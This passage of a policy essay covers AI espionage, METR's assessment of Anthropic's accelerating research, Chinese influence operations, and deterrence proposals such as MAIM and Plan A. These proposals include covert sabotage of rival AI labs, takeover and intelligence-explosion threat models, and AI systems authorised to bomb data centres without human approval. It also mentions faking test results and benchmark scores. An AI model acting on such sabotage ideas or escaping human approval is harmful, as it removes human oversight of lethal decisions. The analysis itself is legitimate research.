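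A researcher who goes home because of such cases can legally take years of experience with them. The United States made this mistake with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. It accused him of being a communist and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the development of the country's missiles. Suspicion can also make espionage harder to detect, because an employee who fears losing her job may not report that a foreign official has approached her.

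### China's fears

Chinese leaders worry about AI's effects at home as well as the theft of their work. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote that advances in AI were directly threatening the country's political and ideological security. He concluded that whoever masters AI will have "grasped the pulse of the times". The Wall Street Journal reported his warning alongside Xi Jinping's fear that the Communist Party could fall as suddenly as the Soviet Union did. On this view, AI endangers the Party even if China wins the race, and falling behind would add a foreign threat to the domestic one.

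Beijing denies stealing technology and says it is a victim of aggressive American spying. Donald Trump more or less confirmed the American spying when he told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

China has also tried to keep its experts at home. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal how much progress Chinese companies had made, or that the Americans might detain them. But foreigners also learn what Chinese laboratories are doing through harmless conversations with visiting researchers, so fewer visits leave American officials more dependent on spies and guesswork.

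### Arms race or ordinary theft?

Much of this theft would probably happen even if the United States and China were on good terms. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over an engineer who had joined OpenAI's hardware division. Apple alleges that he kept a company laptop and stayed close to an Apple employee who continued to share internal information, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI. These are unproven allegations between American companies, but they closely resemble the Ding case. Ding took his employer's secrets and tried to raise money with them, as a dishonest engineer might in any valuable industry.

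Distillation is harder to classify. Chinese developers have turned to resellers and copying partly because American companies refuse to sell to China and the US government limits China's supply of chips. But copying also saves money, so a company with plenty of chips would still be tempted. Anthropic bans accounts and resellers open new ones, but this is little evidence either way, since banks and credit-card fraudsters respond to each other in much the same way.

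The better test is whether governments direct the theft, and there is little public evidence that China's government directs theft from AI companies. The American agencies claim only that Beijing likely knew about the distillation. There is a stronger sign of state involvement in Britain, where the security service MI5 warned in September 2026 that a Chinese research institute was funding academic work on AI and passing it to Beijing's top spy agency. More than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it. If MI5 is right, this was a state operation, but it targeted university research, which is usually meant for publication.

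The public record may understate how much states steal. Courts hear about thieves who boast to investors, but an intelligence service that had copied a model's weights would tell nobody, and a laboratory at level 3 might not notice the loss. The lack of any public report of such a theft is therefore only mildly reassuring.

The American response looks more like an arms race than the known thefts do. The US government has imposed sanctions on Chinese firms in response to what a judge found to be theft for profit, and has responded to copying with official advice to mislead the copiers. Chinese companies that lose access to American chips and models have more reason to copy. The Chinese government can take the sanctions as evidence that the United States wants to hold China back, whether or not any Chinese officials had heard of Ding.

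## What AI developers and governments reveal, hide and claim about their progress

A rival can read what an AI company publishes without stealing anything, but publications are a poor guide to how fast the company is progressing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Before this report, someone who followed only the models on sale could argue that the pace had hardly changed.

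### Why outsiders misjudge the pace

The acceleration showed up most clearly in models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR arrived at 1.9 by adding data from the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could conclude instead that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate stayed the same.

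METR's figure comes from a composite of benchmark scores. METR warned that the composite might overstate Anthropic's progress because benchmarks mostly test work that is easy to mark. It also warned, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the composite had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's best-known benchmark, which measures how long a task AI can complete. According to the article, 66 of the benchmark's 170 tasks took a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven were AI research tasks of at least eight hours. Those seven would be the most useful to a foreign analyst trying to learn whether a laboratory's AI could speed up research.

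Employees' impressions can be worse evidence of progress than benchmarks. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to twelve times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the risk. A spy who heard the estimate from an employee might honestly report a twelvefold acceleration, which would badly mislead the government receiving the report.

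Satellites can find data centres, as they found missile launchers, but METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. An agency that judged Anthropic's progress by that growth would have expected about one year's worth of progress in the year to October 2026, and would have missed nearly half of what happened. A better training method may be a few pages of code and needs no new building. The main sign of it is a better model, which the company can keep to itself. AI agents doing research use a lot of electricity, but from outside they look the same as agents working for customers.

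Even well-informed people underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### A report with most of its best evidence missing

Anthropic gave METR access on condition that it could black out any non-public information. METR could state its conclusions freely and say whether they rested on the blacked-out parts. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster",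 which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about.

Rivals can still learn a good deal from the rest. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of the number. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from researchers using AI as an assistant rather than from AI working alone. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without AI would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice that rate. METR also saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, although its view of this had changed several times. Flyorov's only evidence was a gap in the journals, whereas Anthropic's competitors have METR's assessment that using AI speeds up AI research. They can try it without knowing exactly how Anthropic does it.

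They cannot check most of this. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how the evidence fitted together. It would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. To a follower, the difference is enormous. Suppose a competitor is six months behind Anthropic and keeps moving at the old rate. Measured in months of progress at that rate, Anthropic's lead would grow like this:

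| Anthropic's speed compared with its old rate | Lead now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6 months | about 10 months | about 13 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 30 months | 54 months |

If the leader speeds up 1.3 times, the follower has an ordinary business problem, but if the leader speeds up 3 times, the follower might conclude that it is about to lose for good. In practice the follower would probably speed up too, since it has its own AI, but it would badly want to know how much the leader had sped up.

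The unredacted report is worth stealing because it would help a rival judge the developer's progress. METR's public description of what it examined also shows thieves what to look for. According to the passages that thezvi reproduces, the material included gains in algorithmic efficiency, forecasts for a future model and records attributing progress to particular employees, which a foreign recruiter could use to identify whom to approach.

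Thieves could target the outside evaluator METR as well as Anthropic, because anyone who knows enough to check a company's claims also knows things its rivals want. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One source told Reuters that information the companies may regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

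### Weaknesses in encryption that nobody will describe

On 2 December 2026 the NSA called on operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some of the encryption now in use, but did not describe the discoveries. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the warning concerned something different from the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week, and declined to name the companies.

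A foreign government learns from this that AI has found weaknesses that were not publicly known, some of them in systems still in use. It can set its own models searching, more confident that there is something to find. It also has some reason to believe the warning, because replacing encryption throughout a country's military networks is slow and expensive, which makes the NSA's advice partly a costly signal. But the NSA already wanted the change because of quantum computers, so the announcement added less expense than it seems.

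The foreign government cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Both statements could be true if a flaw affects few systems or is hard to exploit. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so a rival has to wonder whether American spies used the discoveries before anyone announced them.

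The method is the obvious target for theft. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have recently proved hackable, so any code-breaking algorithms they find could be stolen. Prince's remark suggests that some knowledge of the discoveries had already spread beyond those companies, which gives spies more places to look.

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so upgrading encryption will not quickly remove the motive to steal a method of breaking the older encryption. If an embassy sends a cable over a vulnerable system in 2028 and its contents stay sensitive for ten years, a rival that records the cable will benefit from getting the method at any time before 2038, even if the embassy changes its system in 2029. Officials in the United States and elsewhere hope to finish the upgrade by 2031.

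### What Beijing hears

When METR's report appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. Investors could take the report as evidence that Anthropic's product was improving rapidly, and American regulators could take it as a warning. Chinese officials could see from it that Anthropic, which was asking others to slow down, had doubled its own speed.

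Some of what Anthropic presents as safety looks hostile from China. When the critic Nathan Calvin asked what Anthropic really stood for, Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, which thezvi summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They included delaying a model, supporting limits on chip exports and refusing to sell to companies based in China. An American critic may accept the refusal as a sacrifice because it loses Anthropic customers, but a Chinese official is likely to see both it and the chip limits as attacks. Calvin's own list included Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In Beijing this sounds like a promise never to let China catch up, even though in Washington it is an argument for letting a careful company stay in front.

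Chinese officials have long described American chip controls as an attempt to contain their country, so warnings about dangerous AI are easy to dismiss as a pretext when they come from people who support those controls. The response to Amodei's appeal for a slowdown counts against the idea that Washington invented the danger to hold China back. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. If the US government had invented the danger, it would have had little reason to reject the proposal in public. Chinese officials may still have concluded that the United States will not slow down, whatever its companies say.

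Americans who oppose a slowdown in AI development often argue that China is racing to superintelligence and would overtake the United States. There is evidence for this. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the Communist Party adopted recommendations in October 2025 for its next five-year plan that made AI a strategic priority and called for faster innovation. A month earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had told a company conference that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is pursuing AGI.

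But the government's main published programme, "AI Plus", focuses on using AI in industry, science and public services. The plan, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for superintelligence. Chinese developers also give away the weights of many of their best models, which seems inconsistent with seeking an irreversible lead. And China has far less computing power than the United States.

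This evidence is inconclusive. Wu had investors to persuade, as American executives do. A government would leave a secret project out of its published plan. A company that is behind can give its models away to win customers, then stop once it is ahead. The public record is good evidence that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence and that the state mainly wants AI to be used, but it does not establish that the state is running a crash programme. An American official who plans for the worst may still treat Wu's speech as government policy, and a Chinese counterpart may do the same with Anthropic's remark about second place.

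### A plan to fake a missile hit

Rivals can misread each other like this without anyone lying, but governments have also planned to fake technical progress. Khrushchev bluffed about his missiles mostly in speeches, but in the early 1980s the US Army prepared to bluff in tests of an interceptor designed to destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, found that the first two of the four tests included a plan to make near misses look like hits, so that Soviet officials would think better of American missile defences.

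The plan did not affect the outcome of either of the first two tests, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. The interceptor in the fourth test, in June 1984, actually hit its target. A staged collision would have been what Jervis calls a forged index, but there is no sign that the plan fooled anyone in Moscow.

The plan caused trouble in Washington instead. The Defense Department never told Congress about it, although Congress was paying for missile defence and needed to know how well it worked. In the early 1990s *The New York Times* reported allegations that the Army had rigged the successful test too, to win more money from Congress. The GAO found that the collision was genuine. The target carried a radar beacon, as the newspaper had reported, but the interceptor had no receiver for it. The GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier for the interceptor's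 heat sensor to detect. It considered this reasonable, but noted that the department had not told Congress.

The earlier plan to fake a hit made it easier to doubt a real one. The Army's account, *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007), quotes the investigators' conclusion that the experiment was not rigged but leaves out the deception plan they had uncovered.

An AI company could bluff more easily by publishing false benchmark scores. This would be risky for a model on sale, because customers could run the tests themselves, but much safer for an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot try.

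### Influence operations against American data centres

A rival can also try to slow a country's AI programme by turning the public against it. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably based in China, that were writing social media posts about American technology. One group likely worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. These appeared on X with links to genuine news stories. The posts built on concerns many Americans already had, and they mainly deceived readers about who was writing them.

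The second group attacked America's tariffs and its pursuit of technological dominance. OpenAI linked the group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI compared this to a 2022 campaign against Lynas, a rare-earths company whose planned processing plant in Texas threatened China's dominance of that industry.

Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no response. OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, which classifies influence operations by how far they spread. In August, X announced that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had been posting about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that X's examples included the same illustrations as OpenAI's report, so the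 two companies may have found parts of the same operation.

Opposition to data centres is large and mostly home-grown. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from the previous survey in February and March. A few hundred accounts with almost no audience could hardly have caused that rise. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that Spamouflage, a long-running network linked to China, had "no chance" of tipping any real political debate, though he thinks it has been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora (*Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, 2026).

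The accusation against China may matter more than the posts. In June a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign propaganda against American AI. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of data-centre projects in Virginia, but the estimate does not show how much foreigners contributed. OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns X, both need data centres, so both have an interest in blaming China for the opposition. *OpenAI's China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the charge a search for an "external scapegoat". OpenAI's account of what the operators asked ChatGPT to write is good evidence that somebody tried to influence Americans. But if officials treat local objections as a Chinese plot, they will misjudge both China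 and their own voters.

The public evidence is also one-sided. OpenAI and X mainly see what happens on their own services, so they would probably not notice an American campaign against Chinese AI on Chinese platforms.

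## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, and the spying this requires

A government that fears a rival's AI programme can try to sabotage it, as well as spy on it or stir up the public against it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. MAIM depends on intelligence services, and Eric Schmidt had recently written with Kissinger and Mundie about leaders who can no longer trust theirs.

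### A ladder from spying to missiles

If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop new weapons so quickly that no rival could defend itself, even with nuclear arms. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that any major power would disable a rival's project before it reached superintelligence.

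A state worried about a rival's AI work would start with espionage. If it found a dangerous project, it could sabotage the work covertly, through hackers or insiders. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected this response would have little reason to seek sole control of superintelligence.

Hendrycks later defended the idea with his colleague Adam Khoja in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They stress that MAIM works by pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could verify each other's conduct more reliably.

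They also think MAIM is roughly what will happen anyway. Intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI, nor do military hackers to prepare attacks on data centres. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

These are good reasons to think that states could sabotage each other's projects, but weaker reasons to think they would. There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a leading AI project, although successful covert sabotage might leave none. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction.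 They think an attack would become much likelier if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. So MAIM may describe a future crisis better than the present.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to prepare for that crisis by telling each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. Governments would keep their means of sabotage ready, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They would also look for ways, eventually including inspections, to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

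### Spies as a condition of peace

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A government that stops every foreign spy therefore becomes more dangerous to its rivals, because they can no longer tell whether they need to act. Under MAIM, it would have to tolerate some spying for its own safety.

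The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, which could photograph missile silos but not steal or damage the missiles. A spy or hacker inside an AI laboratory may be able to observe its work, steal it and damage it. If the laboratory catches him, it cannot easily tell whether he came to measure its progress, copy its methods or prepare an attack. He may not know either, because his employers can decide later how to use his access.

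Threatening sabotage also requires secrecy. A government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but revealing a secret way into a rival's computers would let the rival block it. The rival therefore has to accept much of the threat without proof, and a state with no such access could make the same threat.

### Can anyone see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks neither side could observe the other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two kinds of error. In his example of a false alarm, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages its AI projects, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service, and China retaliates. In his example of a missed threat, American spies fail to notice a powerful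 new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone in Washington reacts.

Both errors are likely if the watchers rely on what they can count, mostly chips, data centres and computing power, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with far less infrastructure than American companies used, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. METR's report on Anthropic has since strengthened Arnold's case, because it found that the pace of progress had doubled without faster growth in training compute.

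Progress may also come in bursts that end before an agency has checked its first report. There are many places to watch, since Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models, some with several sites. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by releasing their models openly.

MAIM would itself make evidence of a rival's progress less reliable. If getting close to superintelligence invites sabotage, a state that is close has good reason to hide it. Arnold expects states to spread disinformation that understates their progress, perhaps with AI's help. Khrushchev had the opposite incentive and exaggerated his missile force. AI companies, however, still need to impress investors, so a foreign analyst might hear boasts from the companies and modest assessments from their government, and have reason to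 distrust both.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a mistake can do more harm when a government has an attack ready and has announced when it will use it. Without such a plan, a government that wrongly believed its rival was close might only waste money on a crash programme. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that frightened governments will attack in any case, and that an agreed escalation ladder gives them something milder to do first. If they are right about that, MAIM makes false alarms less destructive, but otherwise it turns some harmless mistakes into attacks.

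Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where the threshold is. The clearest line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose for AI is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AIs carry out with full autonomy rather than by assisting people. Crossing that line would be harder to notice than the failure of the American power grid. Even METR, with its access to Anthropic's internal data, relied partly on what staff said to judge how far AI was working alone. A foreign agency would have to make the same judgement from outside before deciding whether to attack.

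How much time rivals would have is also disputed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if waiting until recursion proves too late. An earlier limit gives more time but also covers more ordinary research, producing more false alarms.

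### What the threat has to cost

Even a government that believed the threat might ignore it. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged. By that reasoning it should always carry on, because it then loses the programme only if the sabotage works.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that states would threaten sabotage only in response to the most dangerous kinds of work. A government that avoided fully automated AI research could keep its data centres, its companies and the rest of its AI programme, so it would have something to lose by starting such research. The rival would again need to see which kind of work was going on.

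A determined state could protect its project instead, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that this would be expensive and would show rivals what it intended. They recommend that states avoid defenses against sabotage that others could see as a drastic escalation. But AI companies also have to protect their models from thieves, and many of the same measures, such as isolating networks and vetting staff, keep out saboteurs. A Chinese observer could not be sure whether an American laboratory had tightened its security to stop theft or sabotage.

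Security good enough to withstand cyberattacks would also make the standoff unstable, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), because only missile strikes would be left to deter AI projects. The other side would know that a president who might approve covert sabotage would be much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear power.

American policy advice is already moving away from MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national strategy for deterring attacks on American AI a significant gap. It recommends committing to respond to theft or sabotage with measures such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, under a detailed classified policy and a vaguer public one. But if the United States could deter others from sabotaging its AI while keeping the ability to sabotage theirs, its rivals would lose the protection that MAIM was meant to give them.

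### If the spies succeed, and if they fail

Before MAIM appeared, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that spying presents a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If foreign spies can steal the project's work, they argue, rivals may keep pace and America gains little from the race. If the spies can't, rivals may attack before the project succeeds.

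The claim about successful spying is too simple. A single theft shrinks the leader's lead but doesn't permanently remove it as long as the leader keeps improving its models.

The claim about failed spying has a different weakness, because a rival that sees nothing may not know there is anything to attack. American overconfidence about the Soviet bomb may have helped prevent a war for a similar reason. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need too much energy, construction, equipment and talent to stay hidden. They are probably right that rivals would notice the project, but it is much less certain that rivals would know how far it had got, which determines when they would attack.

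Spies can also succeed at one task and fail at another:

| What the follower's spies can do | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| See the leader's progress and copy its work | The lead shrinks, and the follower has less reason to attack |
| See the progress but copy little | The follower knows that it is losing and roughly how long it has |
| Neither see nor copy much | The follower guesses, and may do nothing or panic |

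The middle row, where rivals can see each other's projects but cannot take them, is the most dangerous for a leader that wants to win. Katzke and Futerman leave it out because they consider only whether espionage works or fails. MAIM's supporters need this case, and they are counting on the leader to stop when it realises that the follower is watching.

Katzke and Futerman think both sides would rather stop if each trusts the other to stop too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). A state should therefore hold back if p is above 1/9, and it would not need very good spies to be that confident.

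A state needs far more certainty if holding back alone means permanent domination by its rival. If that outcome scores −100 instead of 0, the state has to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back too. But if a race would be nearly as disastrous, say −99, the threshold falls back to one in nine. How good each side's intelligence must be therefore depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race. Katzke and Futerman think the difference is small, because a race could bring war or an AI that nobody controls. People who want to race usually think it is large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to them the view that racing alone is even better than mutual restraint. A state that held this view would keep racing even if its spies were certain that the rival would hold back.

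### What Stuxnet delayed

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, as a precedent. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted making it. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while showing the plant's operators normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

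Estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran's uranium enrichment range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, and its production of enriched uranium rose in 2010. That June, a security company in Belarus found the worm, which had spread to computers far outside the plant, and anyone could then study how it worked. Iran built up its own hacking forces, and American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

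The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme continued after the sabotage. Iran accepted limits and inspections in a 2015 agreement, the United States left the agreement in 2018, and American aircraft bombed Natanz in June 2025. The conflict escalated from covert sabotage to open attack, as on MAIM's escalation ladder, but this took fifteen years, with a diplomatic settlement in between.

A delay of a few months would matter more in AI, where a lead may be only a few months long. In other ways, Stuxnet was an easier case than sabotaging an AI project would be. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not do comparable damage to American industry. International inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz, so outsiders could estimate how many had failed. Nobody publishes such counts for an AI laboratory. A saboteur would have to spy on the laboratory again to find out whether the attack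 had worked, and might attack a second time if it wrongly thought the first attack had failed.

### Sabotage or an ordinary fault?

Iranian engineers reportedly spent months blaming sabotage on bad parts and their own mistakes. An AI developer could easily do the same, because large training runs often break down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. Crashes are at least easy to notice, but if a new model turns out worse than its developers hoped, they may never learn whether the cause was a poor idea, bad data, a programming error or tampering.

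Investigators sometimes find malicious code, as they eventually did with Stuxnet, but they cannot prove that there is none. People also have motives to blame sabotage or deny it. A manager whose expensive project has failed would rather blame foreign agents than his own decisions, while a company about to sell shares might prefer to call an attack a technical problem.

The victim's conclusion therefore depends heavily on what it already suspected. Suppose an unexplained failure happens in 80% of projects that a rival is sabotaging and in 20% of those it isn't. A government that had put the chance of sabotage at 5% should raise it to about 17% after a failure. One that had put it at 50%, perhaps because the two countries were already in a crisis, should raise it to 80%. In either case the rival may have done nothing, and it has no good way to prove this. It could open its hacking units' records,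 but nobody would believe they were complete.

Suspicion also does damage inside the laboratory, where staff have to recheck work that was probably sound and managers begin to doubt whether they can trust colleagues, particularly foreign ones. A saboteur may be able to cause much of this damage just by spreading a rumour. A third country could also attack one rival in the hope that the victim would blame the other.

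Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a developer that expects its most dangerous projects to keep failing has reason to give them up, whoever is responsible. But they also want early, mild attacks to warn the target that it has crossed a line. This works only if the target recognises the attack as deliberate and guesses correctly who carried it out and why. If the attack is disguised as a fault, it might delay the project, but the developer would repair the damage and continue. A plainly deliberate attack delivers the warning but puts the victim's government under pressure to retaliate.

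### Data centres within the enemy's reach

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan proposes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. It would replace much of this guesswork with access that the rivals agree on. AI companies would be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check what they were doing.

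Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains how the plan's threat, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, would work. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would keep running only while they received encrypted messages from the other country. If China detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's.

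This deals with several objections to MAIM. Each side would know where the other's chips were and could threaten them without breaking into a network. Nobody would mistake the destruction of a data centre for a software bug. But Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, finds three problems with it.

The first is speed. Under Plan A, countries would stop improving their AI software around 2030 but keep building computers, and would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. After another hundredfold increase by 2040, it might take a day. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation could be too late.

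The attack would also have to be quick, because a government that planned to cheat could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, send troops to guard its data centres and copy its model weights elsewhere before anyone struck.

Forethought worries most about whether the country that was cheated would strike. Fear of retaliation deters both sides in a nuclear standoff, but here it would protect the country that cheated. If China destroyed American data centres, it could expect to lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of their economies. China would end up weaker relative to the United States, which would have more chips in storage. Those chips would survive, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. A Chinese leader would attack only if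 he was convinced that a rapid intelligence explosion threatened everyone.

Forethought suggests that the decision might be left to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable and the response faster, but it would also make false alarms much more dangerous. A system that checked once a day and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. In September 1983, a Soviet duty officer dismissed a false satellite warning of an American missile launch, a human check that a fully automatic system would lack.

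## Reassuring a rival: promises of restraint, inspection and the US–China incident channel

Rivals who threaten each other's data centres assume that the winner of an AI race would be dangerous. The leader could instead try to convince the others that it would leave them alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might do this if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Like Karl Mueller, they worry that a rival might start a war to prevent such an advantage even if none is possible. They think reassurance would also benefit the United States, which would give up only the ability to destroy its rivals and would face a lower risk of war in return.

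### Promises that cost something

A president could simply promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but an aggressive president would say the same. Patell and Guest therefore look at promises that cost something, and distinguish four kinds of cost by when a state pays and whether it can avoid paying:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
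| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third country |

A state could also make it impossible to break its promise. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the state might build only AI systems that refuse to help design weapons of conquest.

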